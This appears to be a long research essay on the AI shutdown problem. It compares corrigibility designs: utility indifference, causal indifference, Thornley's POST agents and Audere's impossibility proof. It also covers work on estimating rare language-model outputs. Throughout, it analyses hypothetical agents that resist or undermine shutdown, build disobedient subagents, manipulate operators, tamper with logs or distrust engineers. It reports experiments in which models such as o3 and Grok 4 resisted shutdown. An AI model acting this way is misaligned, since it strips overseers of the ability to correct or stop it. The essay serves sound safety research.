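Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual gives control back to the humans by using the 1% of visitors whom a human checks at random. The robot earns a point for serving a checked adult, loses a point for serving a checked minor, and gets nothing for serving anyone else. It cannot affect whom the human checks or how old they are, so its decision at the door does not change its expected score at the bar. Only the fines affect its choice at the door. When a visitor looks adult, the robot loses 1/300 of a point on average by giving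 a wristband, 2/300 by refusing one, and a whole point by asking for identification, so it again goes by looks.

At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know whether a human has checked a visitor. But the human corrects every mistake, so any checked visitor is an adult if they have a wristband and a minor if they don't. Serving someone with a wristband can therefore only gain the robot a point, and serving someone without one can only lose it a point. If a visitor looked adult, got a wristband from the robot, and shows no sign of a correction, the chance that they are a checked adult is 2/299. The robot still serves the drink, because the expected gain is positive, though less than a hundredth of a point.

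The general definition requires that each stand-in event can occur only when the real event does. Here, "checked adult" can occur only if the visitor has a wristband, and "checked minor" only if the visitor has none. The robot must also never be certain that neither stand-in event occurs. If it knew that nobody had checked a visitor, serving and refusing would both be worth zero, and it would have no reason to respect the wristband.

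This robot is almost the same as the one whose entire reward counts only when a human checks, and which effectively disbelieves in unchecked visitors. That robot loses 1/100 of a point on average by asking for identification, while this one loses a whole point. Even 1/100 is more than the 1/300 that robot expects to lose by going by looks.

### No reason to prepare for shutdown

An agent may leave the button alone and still make it useless. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project in which its own software will control the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, but this takes slightly longer. Suppose the extra work reduces u by 0.001 units, and machinery running on after a shutdown would reduce s by a million units.

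| | u if the button stays unpressed | s after a press | Correction f(a) | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that obeys the button | 99.999 | 0 | 99.999 | 99.999 |
| Software that ignores it | 100 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button, because the correction subtracts whatever the agent expects to get from s and so offsets the whole million. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving in u and however large the loss in s. They note that the problem comes from their own requirement that the agent act exactly like one that pursues u until someone presses the button. Such an agent cannot give up any u to prepare for a press. They add that Armstrong's version avoids this failure. But in the formula with a random event given above, s cancels in the same way, so that agent has no reason to give up any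 u for obedient software either.

A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* gives the example of Bob, who is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, his payment goes up by £10 to make up for the longer walk. The adjustment uses Bob's position and the traffic at the moment of the press, so he can't profit by having the button pressed after bad luck, and he has no reason to interfere with Alice. But he won't take a route one minute longer to stay close to both places, because the payment would cover any detour.

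Yudkowsky adds that an agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button has no use for the button, and will tend to redesign itself without it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what has to be true for utility indifference to keep humans in charge. Their model also has two decisions, with a possible shutdown request in between. They call a human vigilant if the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would do more harm than stopping it, judging by what the human knows. Utility indifference with a large enough penalty for disobedience works under four conditions:

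1. Any first decision that is best for u, supposing that no request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the agent can still shut down itself and all its subagents on request.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request and some chance of none.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level set at zero.

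Under these conditions, the agent obeys every request that has any chance of arising. But the second condition assumes that the problem with the machinery doesn't occur. As Carey and Everitt point out, an agent that does not prepare for a request may build subagents that won't obey one, and a later penalty can't make the agent do what it can no longer do. The first condition likewise assumes that the agent won't mislead the human while pursuing u, although the correction gives it no reason not to.

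They find that another method, causal indifference, does better on subagents. They credit it to the researcher Jessica Taylor, and it uses the kind of supposition that Soares and colleagues had suggested. The agent maximises

E[u | do(no request)] + E[s | do(request)],

where "do" means that something outside the model sets the request one way or the other, without changing anything that came before it. Both possibilities always count, and the agent cannot shift weight between them. Obedient software for the machinery is now worth 99.999 + 0, and software that ignores the button is worth 100 − 1,000,000, so the agent takes the extra trouble. The lottery device gains it nothing, since setting the request from outside leaves the ticket's chances alone. Causal indifference needs only some obedient policy to exist, because the agent will then avoid decisions that make obedience impossible. It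 also works when one of the two instructions would never have occurred.

Neither method keeps the human well informed. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an AI can manipulate its operator, who would want to shut it down half the time. After manipulation, the operator may not ask for this. If manipulation brings the AI any extra reward, agents of both types manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction they get. This leaves the operator with an expected utility of −1/4, which is worse than shutting the AI down. Indifference removes the incentive to manipulate the operator in order to change the instruction, but not the incentive to manipulate for other reasons, which also impairs the operator's judgement.

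Carey and Everitt propose making vigilance, obedience and harmless shutdown constraints that the agent must satisfy before it pursues anything else. This always gives the result they want if some policy satisfies the constraints. But two of the constraints refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who could specify that function would need a shutdown button much less.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the trade-off. Hudson reports that the reward described earlier, which lets an agent refuse a shutdown without penalty, meets every one of the 2015 requirements except the one about newly built agents, and offers an extension for that one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utilities in strict order and puts the ordinary task last, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on anything above it. The agent with the machinery has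 the opposite priorities and would not give up a thousandth of a unit for the sake of the button. Soares and colleagues had also warned that an agent that puts preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

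## Bets and costs in the ordinary world

Suppose from here on that X is independent of everything the agent can do or observe beforehand. The agent then can't influence X, so it has no way to build an infinite improbability drive, but it can still lose everything it owns on a single bet because it plans with the wrong probability for X itself.

### The probabilities the agent acts on

Consider again the agent whose shutdown signal fails with probability ε. Its first action is worth

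p(a) × E[u | unpressed; a] + (1 − p(a)) × E[u | pressed, X; a],

where p(a) is the probability that the button stays unpressed. An agent that simply maximised u would have E[u | pressed; a] in the second term, the average over all worlds where someone presses the button. This agent averages only over those where the signal then fails. It therefore acts like a maximiser of u that has replaced the true probability P of each world with a distorted one, q:

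- q = P, if the button stays unpressed;
- q = P/ε, if someone presses the button and the signal fails;
- q = 0, if someone presses the button and the signal arrives.

The distorted probabilities still add up to 1. Worlds with a press and a failed signal have a total true probability of (1 − p(a)) × ε. Dividing by ε turns this into 1 − p(a), which is the whole probability of a press. If a press is as likely as not and ε is one in a thousand, the numbers are:

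| | True probability | q |
|---|---|---|
| No press, signal would arrive | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
| No press, signal would fail | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Press, signal arrives | 0.4995 | 0 |
| Press, signal fails | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The likely result of pressing the button drops out of the calculation, and the probability of the unlikely result increases a thousandfold to make up the difference. An agent whose payoff is constant outside X goes further and acts as if every ordinary world were impossible, whether or not anyone presses the button.

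### A bet with a businessperson

Let ε be 10^-100, and suppose the agent has assets worth W. The agent offers a businessperson a deal in which it will make sure that somebody presses its shutdown button. The businessperson gets all the agent's assets if the signal arrives, and pays the agent 10W if the signal fails.

By the true probabilities, the agent can expect to gain

10W × 10^-100 − W × (1 − 10^-100),

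which is a loss of almost exactly W. By q, the signal is certain to fail once somebody presses the button, so the deal is worth a gain of 10W. The businessperson, who uses the true probabilities, is also delighted. They shake hands, the signal arrives, and the agent loses all its money.

The loss doesn't lower the agent's score, because its compensation for shutting down is the average of u over the worlds where the signal fails, and in those worlds it has won the bet and is eleven times as rich. If bankruptcy also makes the shutdown go worse, the compensation cancels that too. The agent has to arrange the press because it would judge the signal correctly without a press. An agent with a constant payoff can skip this step and bet on X directly.

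A careful businessperson would ask such an agent for its stake in advance. After the ordinary outcome occurs, an agent with a constant payoff has no reason to pay its debts. An agent with Armstrong's 2010 correction keeps its original preferences, so it may want its money back.

The agent would accept much worse odds than ten to one. Suppose a deal raises the agent's payoff by g if X happens and causes a loss of L in every ordinary world, measured by what the designers care about. If the agent's payoff is constant outside X, the deal is worth εg to the agent but εg − (1 − ε)L to the designers. To win ten times the agent's assets if X happens, the designers would risk at most about 10^-99 of those assets. The agent would risk all of them to win a penny. Because L doesn't appear in its calculation, it would accept any loss in the ordinary world for any gain inside X, however small.

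Losses can also arise without a bet. The agent has a reason to drain a city's power supply if doing so would leave it slightly better prepared for X. And anyone who can credibly promise it a favour inside X can get it to do anything at all outside X. Such a promise is easy to make, because the person making it will almost certainly never have to keep it. The designers could secure good behaviour in the same way, but they would have to offer more than everyone else.

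### Whether the agent is irrational

The agent makes no mistake by its own utility function. Expected utility theory doesn't dictate what an agent should value, and this agent values money in the ordinary world as little as a traveller values leftover coins from a country they will never revisit. The traveller gets a good deal by swapping the coins for a cup of coffee, however many coins there are. The agent also knows the odds, and would correctly predict that it is about to lose its money. A common way to show that a bettor is irrational is to find a set of bets that it would accept and that together guarantee a loss. That argument fails here because the agent loses only things it doesn't value.

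The same deal is a disaster for the designers. They gave the agent a constant payoff so that it would leave the explosives alone, but they still care about the ordinary world, where they will almost certainly be living when the bet is settled. The agent may well be betting their money. Both parties to the bet expect to gain from it, so neither has a reason to call it off.

Both judgements are correct, so the fault lies in the utility function rather than the agent's reasoning. Making the agent more intelligent would therefore make things worse, because it would find more deals of this kind. Giving it less to stake helps. An AI that can only answer one question before its designers shut it down has no assets to lose and no time to sign contracts, whereas one that manages a company's money could bankrupt the company.

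### Two conditions that conflict

A better design might be expected to keep the agent indifferent to shutdown without these terrible bets. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, showed that no design can do this in every situation. The proof concerns an agent that should pursue a utility function u but be indifferent to some event, such as a shutdown. It uses two conditions:

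- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected u.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected u than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

An agent that breaks the second condition is willing to give up some u, whatever happens, to make the event more or less likely.

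In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should make money by betting on the result without caring who wins. It places its bet by sending a courier to one of the countries. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who will urge the local king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He also charges 0.1 extra to carry a bet against the country he visits.

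| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions then lead the agent in a circle:

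1. If the courier is going to Northland, a bet on Southland has the higher expected payoff, so sane pure bets favours it over a bet on Northland.
2. Sending the bet on Southland to Southland instead saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference favours that.
3. If the courier is going to Southland, a bet on Northland has the higher expected payoff, so sane pure bets favours switching to it.
4. Sending the bet on Northland to Northland saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference favours that, which is where the circle began.

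Audere shows how to build a similar problem for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes. Replacing weak indifference with a milder-looking condition doesn't help. Suppose the agent only has to be indifferent between two actions when they have the same expected u if the event happens and the same expected u if it doesn't. Take an action A with higher expected u than B in both cases, and let C have A's payoffs but B's probability of the event. The agent must prefer C to B by Sane pure bets, and be indifferent between C and A by the milder condition. So it must prefer A to B, which is weak indifference again.

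At least one of these conditions has to be given up. Allowing circular preferences is unattractive, because an agent that would pay a little for each step around the circle could end up where it started, but poorer. An ordinary maximiser of expected payoff gives up weak indifference. It will pay the courier's fee to influence the war, just as it would pay to influence its own shutdown.

Rare-event designs give up sane pure bets. An agent that counted only the worlds where Northland wins would send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. This would pay 1.0 in those worlds, although Northland would then have a 10% chance of winning. The circle arises only if the agent can influence the event. If it couldn't affect who wins, maximising expected payoff would satisfy both conditions. In the bomb example, the designers wanted the agent to be indifferent to the explosives, which it can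 influence, and this makes it bet badly on X, even though it has no influence over X.

Audere applies the result to the agent in *Corrigibility* whose compensation depends on its action. That agent wants paperclips a year from now and is offered a bet on whether anybody will press its shutdown button. The bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days, so it can't affect whether the button is pressed. The agent will accept a bet that creates one extra paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is almost certain. Causal indifference, the method that did better on subagents, has the same weakness because it also ignores paperclips after a shutdown request.

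Audere concludes that designers should look for agents that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways. A commenter on the post doubts that sane pure bets is desirable. In the commenter's example, an AI has the task of raising human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people cleverer but also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a shutdown is close to zero either way, and the virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus. This is a fair objection to treating the condition as a safety requirement, but it doesn't make the bad bets any less harmful.

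Another reader thinks indifference is the wrong goal and an agent should instead want to shut down whenever its users want it to. One reply is that if such an agent also had any reason to keep running, it would benefit from changing what its users want, perhaps by deceiving them about how helpful it is. Indifference is meant to remove that motive.

### Ignoring how long a life is likely to be

Thornley's agents, which compare only possible lives of the same length, also give up sane pure bets, but to a lesser degree. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that under some innocuous-looking conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control its shutdown button later. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to avoid this by giving the agent "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is one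 possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. The agent has no preference between any ten-step life and any twenty-step life, however good or bad they are, and would choose between them at random.

In practice, agents rarely choose between fixed lengths, because almost any action leaves some chance of every length. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. A customer who is about to win a random ice cream, and has no preference among the flavours, won't bribe the seller to fix the draw. Together with some further conditions, this implies a rule called Neutrality+. If two actions leave some chance of the same finite set of lengths, the agent prefers the one with the larger sum

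u₁(a) + u₂(a) + u₃(a) + …,

where u₁(a) is the expected utility of action a on the supposition that the agent's life lasts one step, and so on. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length, given the action. This one leaves the probabilities out.

Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. If it allows the shutdown, it has a 0.9 probability of a short life, in which it makes 1 paperclip, and a 0.1 probability of a long life, in which it makes 3. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip in each case, but the probability of a long life rises to 0.9. Resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing gives 1.2, so an ordinary agent resists. Under Neutrality+, allowing is worth 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting is worth 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent allows the shutdown.

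The sum makes sense only if utilities in short and long lives have a common scale, which training has to provide. The designers can offer the agent two gambles, each with an even chance of a short or a long life. One pays a dollar if the life is short, and the other pays the same if it is long. If they train the agent to be indifferent between them, a dollar counts equally in both lives. If they instead train it to value a dollar in a short life only as much as 50 cents in a long one, it will act as if the short life were half as likely as the long one. So the agent behaves like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect how long it will run, and its designers choose the probabilities it seems to believe.

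A long life therefore counts for exactly as much as training made it count, even if its true probability is 10^-100. In an example of Thornley's, an agent can earn a dollar now, or earn nothing now and three dollars at the next step if it is still running. With equal scales, taking the dollar is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and investing is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. This is sensible in the example, where the agent has a 99% chance of still running. But the sums don't depend on that chance, so the agent would still invest if it were 10^-100.

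The businessperson could exploit this by asking for W now and promising 11W at the next step if the agent is still running. The agent loses W in the short life and gains 10W in the long one, so with equal scales it accepts, however unlikely the long life is. But it would refuse to pay a million dollars now for a million and one later, because it would lose a million in the short life and gain only one dollar in the long one. It would also refuse the businessperson's offer if training had made a dollar in the long life count a hundredth as much as a dollar in the short one. An agent that cares only about X would accept all of these deals if X were the long life. The POST agent can be badly wrong about the odds, but the scales its designers chose limit its errors.

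Thornley criticises Armstrong's agents for making long-term investments even when they are extremely likely to be shut down first. A POST agent can avoid this if its scales roughly match the true probabilities. But if an early shutdown later becomes more likely, its scales stay the same, and it will make the same mistake.

The agent's indifference to probability also makes it reckless about its own shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user one dollar by working or two dollars by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another hundred dollars either way.

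| | Total in a short life | Total in a long life | Chance of a long life | Average earnings | Sum used by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 101 | 0.99 | 100 | 102 |
| Steal | 2 | 102 | 0.01 | 3 | 104 |

The agent steals, which costs its user $97 on average. Thornley replies that any imperfectly aligned agent will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down and retrain it. If they retrain it to dislike theft, so that it places no value on the stolen two dollars, stealing is worth 0 + 100 and the agent chooses to work.

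### The price in performance

David Thorstad thinks designs like this give up too much. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad compares the POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would rather have kept their money. This ignores that paying taxes makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can for each length of life but ignores the chance to live longer.

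Thorstad's main example comes from the training experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays their shutdown. Training rewards them for varying how long the game lasts and for collecting as many coins as possible at each length. They learned to do both almost perfectly. In one grid, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both available coins, while a POST agent presses it only about half the time.

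Suppose the short game yields one coin and the long game yields N. The ordinary agent collects N coins and the POST agent averages (N + 1)/2, so the loss grows without limit as N does. The experiment's measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result in a game of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know this and accept some loss of performance in return for safer behaviour.

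Thornley has an answer to the charge that the POST agent reasons as badly as a driver who refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car, on the grounds that the money is wasted whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. The driver is wrong because they would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a broken one. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it isn't acting against its own interests. But someone defending the ordinary agent could say the same about the bet with the businessperson. In both cases the agent gets what it wants, and the people who rely on it bear the loss.

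Thornley also argues that agents capable enough for the real world won't choose lengths at random, as they do in the grid. They will see that every action leaves some chance of every length, and will apply Neutrality+ instead. But if pressing the button took any effort that reduced the coins collected within each length, such an agent would never press it, and would lose more than it would by pressing it half the time.

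Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad considers the evidence of such resistance thin. In one experiment, researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When told to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 almost did, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. None of these tests involved a task that would have caused serious harm if continued, so they provide little evidence about the cases where a shutdown would matter most.

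Retraining can reduce this drawback by teaching the agent to dislike particular harms, such as theft. It can't remove the drawback entirely, because an agent that gave longer lives the weight they deserve would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

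## What the agent believes inside the rare event

An agent whose payoff is constant outside X bets badly on X itself, but its other plans may still be sensible, depending on what it believes about the rest of the world given X. To calculate u(a), its average payoff inside X, it needs probabilities, given X, for everything else that affects the payoff.

If X is independent of everything else, supposing it changes no other probability. The agent plans for the usual weather, traffic and share prices, in a world where one measurement happened to have an unlikely result. If X has possible causes, supposing it makes them more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any other fact A becomes

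P(A | X) = P(A) × P(X | A) / ε.

Suppose the designers define X as the bomb's failure to explode. Random faults cause this one time in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that a saboteur has disabled the bomb. Given X, the probability of a saboteur is about 0.999. The agent would therefore base all its plans on there being a saboteur, even though there almost certainly isn't one.

Since P(X | A) is at most 1, supposing X can multiply the probability of A by at most 1/ε. If ε is one in a hundred, a one-in-a-billion story can reach at most one in ten million, and the agent can usually ignore it. If ε is 10^-100, the limit excludes almost nothing, because almost any story about how X came about starts with a higher probability than that.

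Even a purely physical X can bring a strange belief with it, namely that the designers were wrong about the physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe if it is. The probability of the catastrophe is then

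0.999 × 10^-9 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed. One chance in a thousand may even be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

The same calculation applies to a bomb whose signal is supposed to fail one time in a billion. Inside X, the agent would think the engineers had probably miscalculated. This is harmless if their mistake affects only one wire. But if noise is stronger than they thought in every wire, X is no longer independent of the agent's other equipment, and the agent might avoid relying on anything electronic. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing an X that happens often enough to test its probability.

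### The event and its record

Designers also have to decide whether the payoff refers to X or to a record of X. Suppose X has a probability of 10^-100, and a log shows whether it has happened. There is also a probability of 10^-20 that somebody tampers with the log to make it show X. Given that the log shows X, the probability that X really happened is

10^-100 / (10^-100 + 10^-20),

or about 10^-80.

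| | Probability | Weight if the payoff refers to X | Weight if the payoff refers to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happens and the log shows it | 10^-100 | almost 1 | about 10^-80 |
| X does not happen, but a tampered log shows it | 10^-20 | 0 | almost 1 |
| X does not happen, and the log is correct | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent whose payoff depends on the log therefore plans for tampering. It considers who might forge a log, what they want and what they will do next. The physical event the designers had in mind has almost no influence on its plans.

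The agent may also be able to do the tampering itself, in which case the probability of the rare entry depends on its actions. Suppose its payoff is 10 when the log shows X and 4 otherwise. If it leaves the log alone, the 10^-20 chance that somebody else will forge the entry adds 6 × 10^-20 to its expected payoff. An attempt of its own with a one-in-a-million chance of success adds 6 × 10^-6. Anyone else with access to the log could get the agent to work for them by offering to forge the entry in return.

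Making the payoff refer to X itself avoids these problems, because a world with a forged log then counts as an ordinary world. But such a payoff is easier to write in a formula than to build, since rewards in training have to depend on something physical, such as a log, a sensor or a switch. A question-answering AI, for example, gets its reward when the system has registered an erasure. If the system always registers erasures correctly in training, the AI's rewards are the same whether it comes to care about the erasure or about its registration.

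If the payoff has to depend on a record, false records should be much rarer than X. Let τ be the probability of a false record, and suppose the system never misses a real X. Given the record, the probability of X is ε/(ε + τ), which is above 99% only if τ is less than about a hundredth of ε. For an erasure event that happens one time in a hundred, the system can register a false one up to about one time in 10,000. For an X with a probability of 10^-100, τ would have to be about 10^-102, and nobody can build a log that reliable. Software errors can go unnoticed for years. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries that appears only with very large lists and took programmers nine years to find.

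### After the event fails to happen

The agent will almost certainly see evidence eventually that X has not happened. Its payoff still depends only on worlds where X has happened, so it now plans for the ones that fit what it has seen.

In Armstrong's design with a signal in a noisy gas, X is the event that noise overwrites the signal. One world in which X happens is nearly normal. The 100-digit code arrives and the second AI starts, as everyone expected, but the noise has erased the code and, by coincidence, written the same code again. The probability of this is ε × 2^-100, or about ε × 8 × 10^-31. If the agent's senses are reliable, no other world in which X happens fits what it has seen, so the agent gives this one all the weight. Apart from the coincidence, this world is just like the actual one, with the second AI running and the usual laws of physics. A plan that suits this world also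 suits the actual one, so the agent's behaviour stays steady.

The agent now has to change its plans, because it had prepared for the second AI to stay off. It knew all along that it would almost certainly have to. Its preparations were still the best by its own standard, since the worlds where it has to abandon them make up only 2^-100 of X. It also had no reason to stop itself from changing course later, because the new plan is better if the noise does happen to write the right code.

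There is no such harmless coincidence when the bomb has a constant payoff. Suppose X is the bomb's failure to explode, and a backup copy of the AI sees the explosion through a camera. In every world that matters to the copy, the bomb didn't explode, so the pictures must be false. Suppose that if the bomb had failed, the chance of somebody showing the copy a fake film would be one in ten million, and the chance of a camera fault producing the same pictures would be one in ten billion. After seeing the explosion, the copy gives the fake film about 99.9% of the weight. It might then ignore instructions from its engineers, because they may be part of the deception in the worlds it plans for.

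An agent that assigns probability zero to President Kennedy's assassination ends up believing in a huge conspiracy. An agent with accurate beliefs, but the same payoff in every world where the president was shot, would act much like it. This second agent would know that the films of the shooting were genuine, but it would act as if they were fake.

The noisy wire avoids this outcome only if the agent's sensors are reliable enough. Suppose the sensors have a one-in-a-billion chance of showing the right code when noise has written a different one. After seeing the right code, the agent has to compare that chance of error with the chance that noise really wrote the right code.

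| Length of the code | Chance that noise writes the right code | Weight on the identical signal after the agent sees the code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 0.001 | 0.999999 |
| 30 digits | 9 × 10^-10 | 0.48 |
| 100 digits | 8 × 10^-31 | 8 × 10^-22 |

With 100 digits, the agent acts as if its sensors are wrong, just as it does with the bomb. A 10-digit code avoids this but has a weaker effect beforehand, because the agent then plans for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the second AI will start. That effect is probably strong enough for most purposes. Sensors that fail by showing random digits are less of a problem, since they would hardly ever show the right code. The dangerous faults are those that favour the right code, such as a display that automatically fills in the expected digits.

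An agent that distrusts its senses this much also undermines its own calculations, because it learned the laws of physics and the reliability of its sensors through those senses. If designers have no further use for the agent once X has failed to happen, they can avoid the problem by shutting it down before it finds out.

### How precise the agent's probabilities must be

The copy that saw the explosion had to compare one chance in ten million with one in ten billion, and nobody has measured either. A short calculation shows how much errors in such numbers matter. Let P and Q be two priors, meaning two assignments of probabilities made before the agent has observed anything. P might be the agent's and Q a perfectly accurate one. Suppose that they differ by at most η on every event, and that P gives X the probability ε. Then for any event A,

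P(A | X) − Q(A | X) = [P(A and X) − Q(A and X)] / ε + Q(A | X) × [Q(X) − P(X)] / ε.

Multiplying out the last term turns it into Q(A and X)/ε − Q(A | X). The first part of this cancels the Q(A and X)/ε in the term before it, which leaves the difference on the left. Each square bracket is at most η in size, and Q(A | X) is at most 1. The two conditional probabilities therefore differ by at most

2η/ε.

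If ε is 10^-6 and the designers can tolerate an error of 0.01 in the agent's probabilities inside X, this bound requires η to be at most 5 × 10^-9. A more careful argument removes the factor of 2 and raises the limit to 10^-8. The limit cannot be any higher, because moving 10^-8 of probability from one world inside X to another changes a conditional probability by exactly 0.01. If ε is 10^-100, even the higher limit is 10^-102.

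An error of 0.01 is often harmless. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 10, it changes u(a) by at most 0.1, so the agent can still tell an action worth 10 from one worth 9. But errors that look just as negligible can determine which action the agent chooses. Suppose ε is again 10^-6 and the agent can either follow a plan worth 10 if noise caused X and 0 if a saboteur did, or hide, which is worth 9 either way. The plan is better as long as the probability of a saboteur, given X, is below 0.1.

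| | Probability that a saboteur causes X | Probability of a saboteur, given X | Value of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 × 10^-7 | 0.05 | 9.5 | Carry out the plan |
| Agent 2 | 2 × 10^-7 | 0.2 | 8 | Hide |

The two agents agree on the probability of X, and their probabilities for any event differ by at most 1.5 × 10^-7. It would take tens of millions of trials to find out which of them is right. Yet this disagreement makes them act in opposite ways, because they count only worlds where X happens. If they weighted every world by its probability, the disagreement could change the expected payoff of an action by at most about a millionth of a unit.

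Some choices are less sensitive to errors in the prior. If one action is better than another in every world inside X, it is the better choice whatever the probabilities are. An agent that overestimates the probability of everything inside X by the same factor also makes no mistake, because the factor cancels when it conditions on X. If X is independent of A under both priors, the probabilities of A given X are P(A) and Q(A), which differ by at most η. But independence has to hold very precisely. In the table, a saboteur who causes X with a probability of one in ten million is enough to make the plan doubtful.

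### Estimates of very small probabilities

People seem to be poor at handling such numbers. A meta-analysis, *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), reports that people are much less likely to insure against improbable disasters than against smaller, more probable losses. It cites research suggesting that they often confuse a low probability with zero. Low demand for insurance is weak evidence for this on its own, because people may also go without insurance to avoid the effort of finding out about premiums and risks.

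AI models allow a more direct test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave small language models random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured by running each model about four billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs. Counting how often the token appears in that many runs almost always gives zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

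Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by their ratio to the true probability, because ordinary measures of error can be tiny even when an estimate is wrong by many orders of magnitude. If the true probability is 10^-100 and the estimate is 10^-10, the squared error is only about 10^-20, although the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^90. Such errors matter to an agent that cares only about X, because its choices depend on the ratios between tiny probabilities.

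Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a new method on the same test. It works with the model's activations, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its output, and reaches the rare event in stages:

1. Take 2,000 sets of activations and keep the 40% that come closest to producing the token.
2. Copy these until there are 2,000 again, and shift the copies at random without letting them fall back below the level already reached.
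3. Repeat until the activations produce the token, then multiply together the fractions kept at each stage.

About 23 stages are enough to reach one in a billion. The best earlier activation-based method tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The new estimates were less biased but more scattered. Depending on the model and the kind of string, a one-standard-deviation error was a factor of between 5 and more than 1,000, compared with between 4 and about 60 for the earlier method. Methods that search for inputs producing the token often found none and returned zero. The true values are also uncertain, by about 48% at one in a billion, but that is far too little to explain these errors.

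Parulekar and Liu's method has to assume a prior, which is a probability curve for how the activations vary. In one of their checks, the choice of curve greatly affected the estimates for the hardest strings. A normal curve made 92% of them at least a thousand times too low. A curve that gives extreme values more probability reduced this share to 8%, and one that gives them still more reduced it to zero. The check used only 12 tokens for each kind of string, and the choice of curve made much less difference on two other kinds.

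The most accurate recent results come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied a simpler case, basic untrained neural networks with random weights. Its method calculates how the statistics of a network's activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. With as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. For the same computation, running inputs and counting how often such a rare event happens is less accurate than guessing zero. The method was more accurate than every alternative the paper tested until the probabilities fell to around two in a hundred million. But Wu and colleagues expect that trained networks will need a different approach.

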